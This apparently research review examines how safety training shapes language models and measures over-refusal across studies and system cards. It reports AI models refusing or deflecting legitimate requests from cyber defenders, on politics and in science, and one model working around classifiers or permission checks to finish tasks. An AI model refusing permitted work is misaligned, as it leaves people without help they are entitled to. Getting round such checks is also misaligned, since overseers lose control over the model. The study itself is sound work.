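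Zhang and colleagues also found that prompting can recover much of the lost variety. They asked a model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. On creative writing, this recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. When they asked for US states this way, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a large collection of pretraining text. Direct requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas.

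These results fit Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that tuned models can state a spread of answers that they don't reproduce, but the results don't identify typicality bias as the cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) links the same gap to instruction tuning. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites earlier findings that the collapse to a single answer gets worse at every stage after pretraining. If those stages include supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use preference pairs, raters' tastes can explain only part of the collapse.

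There is less evidence that raters reward caution for its own sake. Refusals of harmful requests are deliberately rewarded, but it is unclear whether that reward extends to refusals of legitimate ones. This may depend on who the raters are. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which raters agreed with the researchers only 77% and 63% of the time.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) offers a method researchers could adapt to test this. It traces several biases in reward models to features that were more common in the preferred answers in their training data. It then adds pairs in which the rejected answer has the unwanted feature. Retraining on these pairs reduced the reward models' average miscalibration by 6.9%, so the data contributed, though much of the error remained.

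To test whether the reward model made a language model more cautious, a researcher could give the reward model two answers with the same correct paracetamol dose, one with an extra paragraph of warnings. If it consistently scores the longer answer higher, the researcher could check whether it also favours extra warnings about removing a wine stain. This would show whether it rewards warnings about medicine specifically, or warnings or length in general. Retraining the reward model with the preferences reversed, then tuning the language model again, would show how much of the language model's hedging came from the reward.

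### How the network separates harmful requests

Rewards and examples push a model towards certain answers, but how far the effect spreads to questions that training didn't cover depends partly on what the network's internal activity has in common across requests.

Jain and colleagues studied this in small models trained on an artificial language. Each input paired a task with an object, much as "design" can go with "bicycle" or "bomb", so neither part alone made a request unsafe. They compared the models' weights before and after safety tuning. The weight change had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. It pushed the internal activity for unsafe inputs in directions that the original weights hardly produced, and the activity for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters.

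They then added different amounts of the weight change:

W(s) = W_before + s × (W_after − W_before)

Setting s = 0 gives the model before safety tuning, and s = 1 gives the model after it. Raising s increased the separation between the clusters. For a model with supervised safety tuning, raising s above 1 also made it more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) without harming its performance on safe inputs.

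If large models work the same way, the side effects should mainly affect legitimate questions that the network groups with unsafe ones, perhaps because they contain alarming words. The experiment can't show how the network would group the paracetamol question, since every input was designed to be either safe or unsafe. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they compared pretrained models with chat models, so some of the separation may come from instruction tuning.

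Later studies also find that safety tuning changes the network selectively, although they don't all find the same structure. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared directions in the internal activity of base and tuned models. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in both, but the refusal direction was different. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied one multilingual model and found that the signal for harm was strongest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies a refusal grew towards the later ones. Their directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of at most 0.10. A model can therefore detect harm equally well in several languages and still refuse more often in some of them.

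*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that a single direction captures refusals of harmful requests, but that refusals of safe requests vary with the task. This may help explain the mixed results of Ku and colleagues' survey experiment, because removing one general refusal direction could leave task-specific caution in place.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea that safety has a separate place in the weights. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which alignment or safety tuning had changed the weights. They then trained the tuned models further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay along those directions. Compared with keeping random directions, this preserved more of the gain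 in mathematics but also more of the harmfulness.

In a second test, they trained on a mixture that was 20% harmful and removed the part of the change along the main directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. They conclude that any training has a large effect along these directions, and that safety is entangled with general learning.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear because they asked different questions. Jain and colleagues asked which inputs a safety change affects, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether later harmful training uses the same directions. The training also differed. Ponkshe and colleagues made their safety-tuned versions by training base models on the safe answers in a dataset of questions. This probably also taught the models to answer questions in general, which alone could make the change look less specific to safety.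 But Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produced overlapping internal activity, which is hard to reconcile with a clean division in large models.

A related dispute concerns whether safety training suppresses facts. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, looked for attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, involved in both refusals and false answers. They found a notable overlap in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They also found a direction in the model's activity that made its answers more or less truthful, and pushed the model along it by different amounts:

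| Push towards truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Successful attacks on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

Strong pushes towards truthfulness clearly weakened refusals of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign that aggressive safety training suppresses factual knowledge. But the experiment changed truthfulness and measured refusal, so it doesn't test that claim directly. A better test would strengthen refusal and measure accuracy on harmless factual questions.

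It is also unclear whether the push made the model more truthful or just more willing to answer. In the paper's example, the original model refuses to answer a question about race and crime, while a "truthful" response gives statistics. All six crime rates in that response end in 44.6 or 44.9, which strongly suggests that the model invented them.

Du and colleagues' results also count against widespread suppression. While a model judged a false statement, they replaced parts of its internal activity with the corresponding activity from a true one, to find which parts changed its verdict. The resulting maps for the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on every dataset. Activity copied from the base model also nearly always worked in the tuned one. But the statements were simple, such as which country a city is in, so the results could still be different for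 facts on sensitive topics.

Some accounts hold that safety training changes a model's output without fully changing what underlies it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats these accounts as hypotheses about particular models, not settled explanations. They are also compatible with any of the explanations based on rewards or data. For example, a reward for caution might make a model refuse more often, while shared activity determines which legitimate questions it refuses.

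Jain and colleagues' scaling experiment would be a useful test to run on a real model with checkpoints from just before and after safety tuning. A researcher could raise s from 0 to 1 and measure how the model's answers change on harmful requests, legitimate sensitive questions and neutral questions. The weight change is selective if only the answers to harmful requests change.

### A diagnostic order

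The explanations predict different results in four tests, which are easiest to interpret in the order of the columns:

| Possible cause | Stage where the change appears | Higher β | Fewer refusal examples | Neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak KL penalty | DPO or reinforcement learning | Change shrinks | Fewer refusals, but narrowing remains elsewhere | Also narrow |
| Typicality bias | DPO or reinforcement learning | Change shrinks | Little effect | Narrow towards the starting model's favourites |
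| Reward for caution | DPO or reinforcement learning | Change shrinks | Change shrinks if the refusals are in the preference data | Little change |
| Supervised answers from few sources | Supervised fine-tuning | No effect | Little effect | Also narrow |
| Refusals in supervised data | Supervised fine-tuning | No effect | Change shrinks | Little change |

**Compare checkpoints stage by stage.** This comes first because it needs no new training if the developer has released the checkpoints. Two studies did it for the 7B versions of Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in meaning across 15 general tasks, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the models gave unsafe answers on a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. The table puts their results together:

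| Stage | Variety kept, Think | Variety kept, Instruct | Unsafe answers, Think | Unsafe answers, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% | above 8.9% | above 3.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 7.6% | 3.9% |

In the Instruct version, DPO reduced variety by a further 23 percentage points while unsafe answers became more common, so stronger refusal is a poor explanation for the loss. After supervised fine-tuning, the Instruct version also gave fewer unsafe answers than the Think version, yet kept much more variety.

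The source of the supervised answers is a more likely explanation. Two models wrote the reasoning examples for the Think version. Supervised fine-tuning for the Instruct version started from the resulting checkpoint and used answers from a broader set of sources. The model then regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. Suppressing the Think version's written reasoning didn't bring the variety back, so the loss was in the weights, not the format of the answers.

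The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, but average variety changed by only a few points. This is compatible with the theory, because real training stops long before the optimum. The predicted loss of variety is clearer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the Instruct version lost 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning. The reward there favoured one dominant way of solving each problem.

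Each Olmo stage changed both the data and the training method, so comparing the checkpoints can show at which stage a change occurred but can't fully separate the effects of the two. Some differences also begin before fine-tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO to models that had seen different data at the end of pretraining. The model that saw safety data there had slightly lower general ability. Since the later training was identical, the paper could attribute this difference to pretraining.

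If the change appears in DPO or reinforcement learning, the next step is to repeat that stage with several values of β, keeping the data, reward scale and starting checkpoint the same. If the shift shrinks as β rises, the objective or the reward is the likely cause. The slope test can then help show whether typicality bias contributed. This step is unnecessary if the change appeared in supervised fine-tuning.

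The researcher can vary the share of refusal examples by training with none, half and all of them, replacing those removed with ordinary examples to keep the total the same. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether the differences are larger than chance. Tülu 3 tested only the two extremes for supervised fine-tuning, so its result can't show whether a small share of refusals would have produced most of the effect. If the model remains cautious with no refusals in the data, the caution may come from pretraining, from the models that wrote the other answers, or from a mismatch between the training answers and the model's own way of writing.

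Comparing models trained on different kinds of safety examples also helps identify the cause. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but taught one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The differences between the versions were generally similar to those between o3 and GPT-5, two products that also differ in many other ways. This makes it more plausible that the safety method explains part of the difference between the products.

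The researcher should run the same harmless questions on every model from the earlier steps, including some with a known correct distribution, such as Ansari's random numbers. It helps to ask each model to state the distribution as well as draw from it. If a model trained without any refusals still picks 17 nearly every time, changing the safety data won't restore its variety. If neutral answers stay varied across the models and only answers about medicines narrow as the share of refusals in the training data rises, the refusal examples are the likely cause.

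## Measuring refusals of legitimate requests

Removing refusal examples from the training data may make a model less cautious, but that is an improvement only if the extra answers go to legitimate requests. Researchers therefore have to measure both the over-refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests the model declines, and the harmful-answer rate, which is the share of harmful requests it helps with. Both are needed because a model can easily bring the harmful-answer rate to zero by refusing every request, or the over-refusal rate to zero by answering every request.

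### Building a test

Harmful and benign prompts taken from different collections will probably differ in subject, length and technical detail as well as intent. A low refusal rate on the benign prompts may then only mean that they were easy. Matched prompts reduce this problem. *OpenSafeIntent* contains 115 sets, each built around one task and one kind of help, such as an explanation or a plan. Every set has a benign version, a malicious version and a dual-use version that could plausibly serve either purpose, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. For example, a nurse assessing a patient might ask what dose of paracetamol damages the liver, a second person might ask the same question and say they want to poison a relative, and a third might ask it without giving a reason.

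GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each version conveyed the right intent and still matched the others in its set. Four students then reviewed the sets and judged that the versions in every set shared a topic, but in about 7% of their verdicts, they said the prompts didn't sound like a person had written them. Real requests are messier than generated ones, so a good test includes both.

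A test for over-refusal needs matched prompts for every topic and language its results are meant to cover, and a separate refusal rate for each combination. Suppose a model refuses 20% of legitimate questions about drugs in Hindi and none in 19 other combinations of topic and language. If all the groups are the same size, its average over-refusal rate is 1%.

Each answer then needs one of at least four labels: full answer, partial answer, deflection or refusal. A partial answer might explain how paracetamol damages the liver but leave out the dose. Counting only refusals would record partial answers and deflections as successes, while grouping together everything short of a full answer would treat a missing detail as a refusal. If a program assigns the labels, people should check a sample of the answers under each label.

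Measuring a low refusal rate also requires many prompts. If a model refuses legitimate requests with probability p, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. Seeing no refusals in 300 prompts is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

### Both error rates in Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both error rates on prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The testers switched off Anthropic's separate safety filters. They tested the model both without a system prompt, as developers can use it through Anthropic's API, and with a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot. In the table, "harmless" is the share of harmful requests that the model did not help with.

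| Model | Harmless, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |

In all four models tested with and without the system prompt, the prompt reduced harmful answers and increased over-refusal. For Fable 5.1, harmful answers fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. The balance between these effects depends on what share of requests are harmful. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages on sensitive topics are harmful and that real messages resemble the test prompts. The system prompt would then prevent about 5 harmful answers and cause about 34 refusals of legitimate requests.

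Models that give fewer harmful answers sometimes over-refuse more, but over-refusal can also fall without making answers more harmful. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 gave fewer harmful answers than Opus 5 but over-refused three times as often. Fable 5.1 over-refused less than Fable 5 there while giving almost exactly the same share of harmless answers. On the API, where Fable 5 already over-refused very rarely, Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers. Anthropic also found that, on cyber-related coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more.

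Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained in detail how to make an injection safer, an answer a needle exchange might want. Anthropic graded conservatively and counted many such answers as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. Both the harmful-answer rate and the over-refusal rate therefore depend on the developer's policy as well as on the model.

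The benign prompts were also fairly clear-cut. Anthropic tests ambiguous ones too, but this part of the card gives no separate rate for them. When prompts instead asked for help with opposing political positions, the same model refused 2.1% of them on the API, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. An over-refusal rate of 0% therefore applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

It also applies only to single messages. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases on the API and 94% on claude.ai. The card reports no over-refusal rate for long conversations, where an alarming message might make a model more cautious and lead it to refuse later harmless questions.

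### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher refusal rate. Its data are 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders with permission to do the work. The models refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

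Requests containing one of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The students wrote different requests, so those with these words may also have asked for riskier things, although Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. Isolating the effect of a word would require changing only that word in a request.

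Attack words can't explain most of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained one, so roughly 250 of the 291 refused requests did not. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict refusals and scored them by AUC, the chance that a refused request gets a higher predicted risk than an answered one. A classifier given only attack words and claims of permission scored 0.572, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. One given embeddings of the full requests scored 0.827. The models probably refused requests that as a whole resembled harmful ones, as a question about how to remove malware resembles one about how to write it.

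Saying that the work was authorised didn't help. Requests with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized" were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. Removing those phrases lowered the rate to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed nearly the same, but rerunning the original wording would show how much of the drop was chance. The 50% refusal rate for requests with both an attack word and a claim of permission is the weakest evidence because, judging by the percentages, it rests on about ten requests.

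Models may discount claims of permission because attackers make them too. They can also recognise a good reason and still refuse. MINT Research's *Evaluations of Model Judgment and Safety* (2026) tested requests for help evading rules that didn't deserve enforcement, for example because an exception was justified or the authority behind the rule was illegitimate. The models discussed the rule's defect in 57.5% of these cases, compared with 4.5% of control cases where the rule was sound. They also discussed it in 56.5% of their refusals of these requests. Grok-4 helped most often, in 58.0% of the cases with defective rules, but it also helped in 33.5% of the control cases, so its score partly reflects a general willingness to help people evade rules.

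### Why 12.2% and 0% can both be right

The two studies differ most obviously in how they count refusals. Anthropic counts a benign request as refused when the model declines to engage. Campbell and colleagues group refusals, deflections and vague help together, and identify them by searching for stock phrases. One of these phrases, "could be used for", might also appear in a warning attached to a complete answer.

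They checked the method by labelling 200 responses themselves. The search flagged 50% as refusals, while people labelled 35% that way, and the two agreed on 80%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. But the search flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample must have contained an unusually large share of flagged responses. The figures imply that people confirmed 65 of the 100 flagged responses and found 5 refusals among the other 100. If those proportions held throughout, the true rate would be

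0.65 × 12.2% + 0.05 × 87.8% ≈ 12.3%

This is almost the same as the published rate. Five missed refusals are too few for a precise estimate, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. Even so, over-counting alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the studies.

The models and the requests probably matter more. Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024, and refusal rates differed by a factor of three even among those models. Some of the competition requests would look suspicious to anyone who didn't know the setting. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student had permission to attack those systems for training, but a developer's policy might well class the request as dual-use. Anthropic's average, by contrast, covers 16 areas and uses prompts that the company's policy clearly allows.

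In another test in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gave its models 61 permitted cyber requests, including dual-use ones such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, and ran each ten times in its coding tool. The model behind Fable 5.1 helped 98.4% of the time and refused 90.3% of a separate set of malicious requests. Opus 5 helped 99.7% of the time but refused only 83.6% of the malicious requests.

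Newer models therefore seem to handle security work much better than those of 2024, though the different prompts make it hard to say by how much. Running the competition requests through current models and having people label the answers would settle this. It would also help to repeat the test with Anthropic's external filters on, since Anthropic left them off in both of its tests and people who use Fable 5.1 for security work can't turn them off.

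### Refusals on political topics

It is harder to agree on which political requests a model should answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, largely avoid this problem by comparing requests that differ only in the place they mention. They wrote 216 requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Half asked for help organising other people, for example to sign a petition, and half only expressed an opinion.

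The table gives refusal rates in English for four models developed in China (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four developed in the United States (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

| Requests | Chinese-developed | US-developed |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
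| Organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The first three rows are strong evidence that the mention of China itself raised the refusal rate. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but recommended official channels when the city was Chinese. Even when requests supported the government, the Chinese-developed models refused 53.7% of those that involved organising, compared with 23.6% of those that expressed an opinion. On matched requests with no political content, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 points. A general tendency to refuse requests involving criticism or organising therefore can't fully explain the pattern.

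These models also refused about 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. They could tell the two kinds of request apart. When asked in Chinese to classify the requests, the three models that never refused this task correctly labelled 95.2% of the purely critical ones as not mobilising people.

Repeating the experiment in Chinese shows why deflections should be labeled separately from refusals. Deflections, including heavily qualified replies that didn't give the requested help, made up 23.0% of political answers in Chinese and 2.2% in English. The gap between requests about China and those about a foreign democracy was about 62 points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English. An audit that counted only explicit refusals would have made the Chinese answers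 look more helpful than they were.

The results don't identify the cause of the difference. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the companies' own filters as refusals, so some of it may come from those filters rather than the models' weights. The results also can't separate the effects of safety training from those of pretraining data, or show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern. A broader comparison is much less convincing than the comparison of identical requests. Across 58 matched pairs of political and non-political harmful requests, the gap between Chinese- and US-developed models was 18.4 points larger on the political ones. With only eight models, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

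The US-developed models' higher refusal rate for China fits a study by the Meta Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the board put seven questions about criticising authorities to ten commercial models, in English, as a user in Australia. The models were much more willing to criticise authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in countries that restrict such criticism, including Cambodia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Claude wrote pamphlets criticising Donald Trump and King Charles but declined to write one about Thailand's king or China's leader.

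The board couldn't determine why, but suggested that models may pick up biases from their training data or that companies may be weighing legal and commercial risks. Seven questions are too few for precise rates, but they show a difference that a test based only on opposing political views could miss, because a model might treat left- and right-wing positions equally and still refuse to criticise particular governments. LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026) describes a position paper on a related danger, which is that the methods that teach a model to refuse questions about bombs can also suppress legitimate questions about history and politics.

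### Safe completions

Refusal rates can also fall because a model gives partial answers instead. OpenAI's safe-completions training encourages this by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score to get the reward. The safety score is lower for more severe violations. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing the task or by offering something else useful, such as a safer alternative or a clear reason for refusing. A bare "I can't help with that" therefore gets a low reward, even though it is safe.

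Multiplying the scores doesn't strictly limit unsafe content, although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being helpful within safety constraints. An extra detail that lowers the safety score still increases the reward if it raises helpfulness by a large enough proportion. For example, moving from h = 0.5 and s = 1.0 to h = 0.6 and s = 0.9 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.54. Training could therefore favour an answer that breaks the policy slightly over a less helpful one that follows it.

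Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. By an automated grader's judgment, GPT-5's answers were safe more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. People then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model had written them. They also compared the controlled pair of models that differed only in their safety training:

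| | o3 | GPT-5 | Trained to refuse | Trained for safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 85% | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% | 30% | 53% |

The helpfulness figures leave out ties. The gap in helpfulness was almost as large in the controlled pair. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

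The benefit is less certain for people with legitimate requests. In the controlled pair, helpfulness on a four-point scale rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. These scores don't measure how often either model refused legitimate requests. A bare refusal gets 1 point and general safety advice gets 2, so much of the gain on malicious prompts probably came from more informative refusals. The averages also exclude unsafe answers, so the two models' scores cover somewhat different prompts.

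*OpenSafeIntent* tested 20 models and found that cautious-sounding answers are often unsafe. On dual-use prompts, graders judged 58% of high-level answers on the original topic unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and only 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. For example, if someone asks how burglars get past a type of lock, a general account of its weak points may still help a burglar, while specific advice on choosing a better lock is useful and much safer. The results show that leaving out the steps isn't enough to make an answer safe. They don't prove that vagueness makes answers less safe, because the models may have given high-level answers mostly to the riskiest prompts.

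Small changes in wording also affected the answers. Across five wordings of the same dual-use request, the models gave only safe answers in 53% of cases, only unsafe ones in 21%, and a mixture in 25%. The safe answers could also differ in usefulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the most and least useful safe answers to the same request averaged 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.08 for GPT-5.4. A person could therefore get much less help from Sonnet just by phrasing the question differently, without being refused.

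Averages can also hide inconsistency between intents. Suppose a model answers ten sets of three prompts, one benign, one dual-use and one malicious, and three of its 30 answers are unsafe. Its average safety is 90% in either case, but nine sets are completely safe if all three unsafe answers are in one set, and only seven are if they are in different sets. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 gave only safe answers in more of the sets.

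A model can identify a request as risky and still answer it unsafely. The researchers took dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what kind of answer would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had given neither. MINT Research observed the reverse, with models identifying a good reason to help but still refusing. Both results suggest that asking a model to judge a request is a poor substitute for testing how it responds.

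The exact percentages depend heavily on the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its scores differed from those of human graders by an average of 0.78 for answers to dual-use prompts, compared with 0.21 for malicious prompts. The human graders also disagreed more with each other about answers to dual-use prompts, where safe completion matters most.

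### False alarms from external classifiers

A product can block a legitimate request that its model would have answered. The filters around Fable 5.1, which Anthropic calls classifiers, cover areas such as cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, the cybersecurity system works in two stages. A small detector checks the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags any that look related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and whether the request is blocked depends on both results. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

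The over-refusal rate of 0% doesn't include these blocks, because the testers had switched off the classifiers. The same distinction applies to the previous release, Fable 5. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for the model itself, but users soon complained about the product. *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes a bug report from someone whose sessions nearly always switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn, including one where they had typed only "hello!". Another user couldn't get help editing a security architect's résumé. These complaints show that false alarms happened, but not how often.

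Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch statement that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the older model. People in some professions could still be interrupted often. If 10% of sessions involved biology or security and all the switches happened in those, up to half of them would be affected. The figure also doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms.

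Independent tests suggest that people who use a model for science would have questions blocked far more often than the average user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when the testers counted blocked questions as failures. The classifiers must therefore have blocked roughly four in ten questions on an ordinary science exam. Users would still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so counting every block as a total failure overstates the practical loss.

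To measure how often Fable 5.1's classifiers wrongly block security work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions, such as those fixing known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic checked how many each product's classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyber tasks. Real sessions are a good source of test material, but excluding those that mixed defence with anything else may have made the sample easier than much professional work.

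Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier wasn't meant to make it. For example, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for that search. They see the block as a refusal of a legitimate request, but Anthropic doesn't count it as a false positive. A useful report would therefore count intended blocks separately from mistakes. Retraining the classifier can reduce mistakes, but only a change of policy or special access for verified users will reduce intended blocks.

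### The misuse–misalignment hypothesis

In a forum post of 22 November 2026, *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that*, simeon_c (2026) argues that safeguards against misuse can not only block legitimate requests but also make a model misbehave on anything close to a forbidden topic. The post followed an incident in which AI agents in effect refused to obey simeon_c's cofounder. simeon_c reasons that developers train models to resist manipulation far more persistent and sophisticated than any person could withstand, and that this might teach a model to treat its user as an enemy whenever a conversation comes near cyberattacks or biological weapons. The post compares the result to trauma and paranoia.

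This is an untested hypothesis. The post's evidence is one incident and the observation that recent problems have been concentrated in cybersecurity, and nobody has replied to it on the forum. A simpler possible explanation for the concentration is that cybersecurity tests give models the tools and instructions to break into systems, which makes serious incidents more likely there whatever effect the safety training had. The Fable 5.1 card describes rare cases in which the model worked around classifiers or broken permission checks. According to Anthropic, it did so to finish the user's task, which doesn't look like hostility towards the user.

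simeon_c proposes giving models a series of prompts that range from cyber-related to clearly unrelated, and measuring misbehaviour towards the user along the way. The prediction is a steep rise near the forbidden topic. By itself, a rise would be weak evidence, because tasks closer to hacking may offer more chances to do damage. Another proposal in the post would deal with this by testing models that have weaker built-in safeguards and combining each with filters of different strictness. The quantity of interest would then be

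(M_near − M_far with safeguards) − (M_near − M_far without safeguards)

where M is the rate of misbehaviour on prompts near the forbidden topic or far from it. If misbehaviour rises from 1% to 5% with safeguards and from 1% to 4% without them, the safeguards account for at most 1 of the 4 extra points.

simeon_c would already remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including the filters, and would keep external classifiers for biological risks while removing the safeguards trained into the model. The post concedes that this would give unskilled attackers more capable tools, but expects defenders to benefit too. That recommendation depends on a large effect that nobody has yet measured, and on how many serious attacks already use these models despite the safeguards. Developers have most of the data needed to estimate both. Anthropic, for example, already keeps a "helpful-only" version of its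 model without safeguards, which could serve as the comparison.

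## Measuring and reducing the loss of general ability

Safety fine-tuning can make a model worse at work that has nothing to do with safety, such as mathematics or coding. The safety tax is the size of that drop:

tax = score just before safety fine-tuning − score just after it

If a model solves 80% of a set of problems before safety training and 74% afterward, its tax on that set is 6 percentage points. *SAVeR²* defines the tax this way for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the change from the pretrained model's score instead, so gains from instruction tuning can hide a loss from safety training. If instruction tuning had raised this model's score from 60% to 80%, that definition would show a gain of 14 points.

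### What to hold fixed

Scores from before and after safety training are comparable only if the test conditions, including the prompt, stay the same. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that a common coding test distorts scores by starting each answer with a sentence announcing a finished Python script. This sentence makes a reasoning model skip its reasoning, which lowers its score. It also gets a safety-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often refuse. They suspect that this explains why an earlier study found unusually low coding scores before safety training and high ones after it.

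The limit on answer length also affects scores. *DoubtLess* (2026) gave a model zero on any problem it was still reasoning about after 32,768 tokens. This happened in 13% of runs on the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and 3% on the 2024 one. Safety training that makes a model's reasoning longer or shorter can therefore change its score even if the model is just as good at mathematics. Reporting how many answers reached the limit would reveal this.

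Chance can also make a model appear to have lost ability. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. On AIME, one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Averaging reduces this variation but can still leave differences of several points. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024 ranged from 42.9% to 47.5% across three seeds, even with eight answers per problem. Its average over four contests varied less, from 34.0% to 35.3%.

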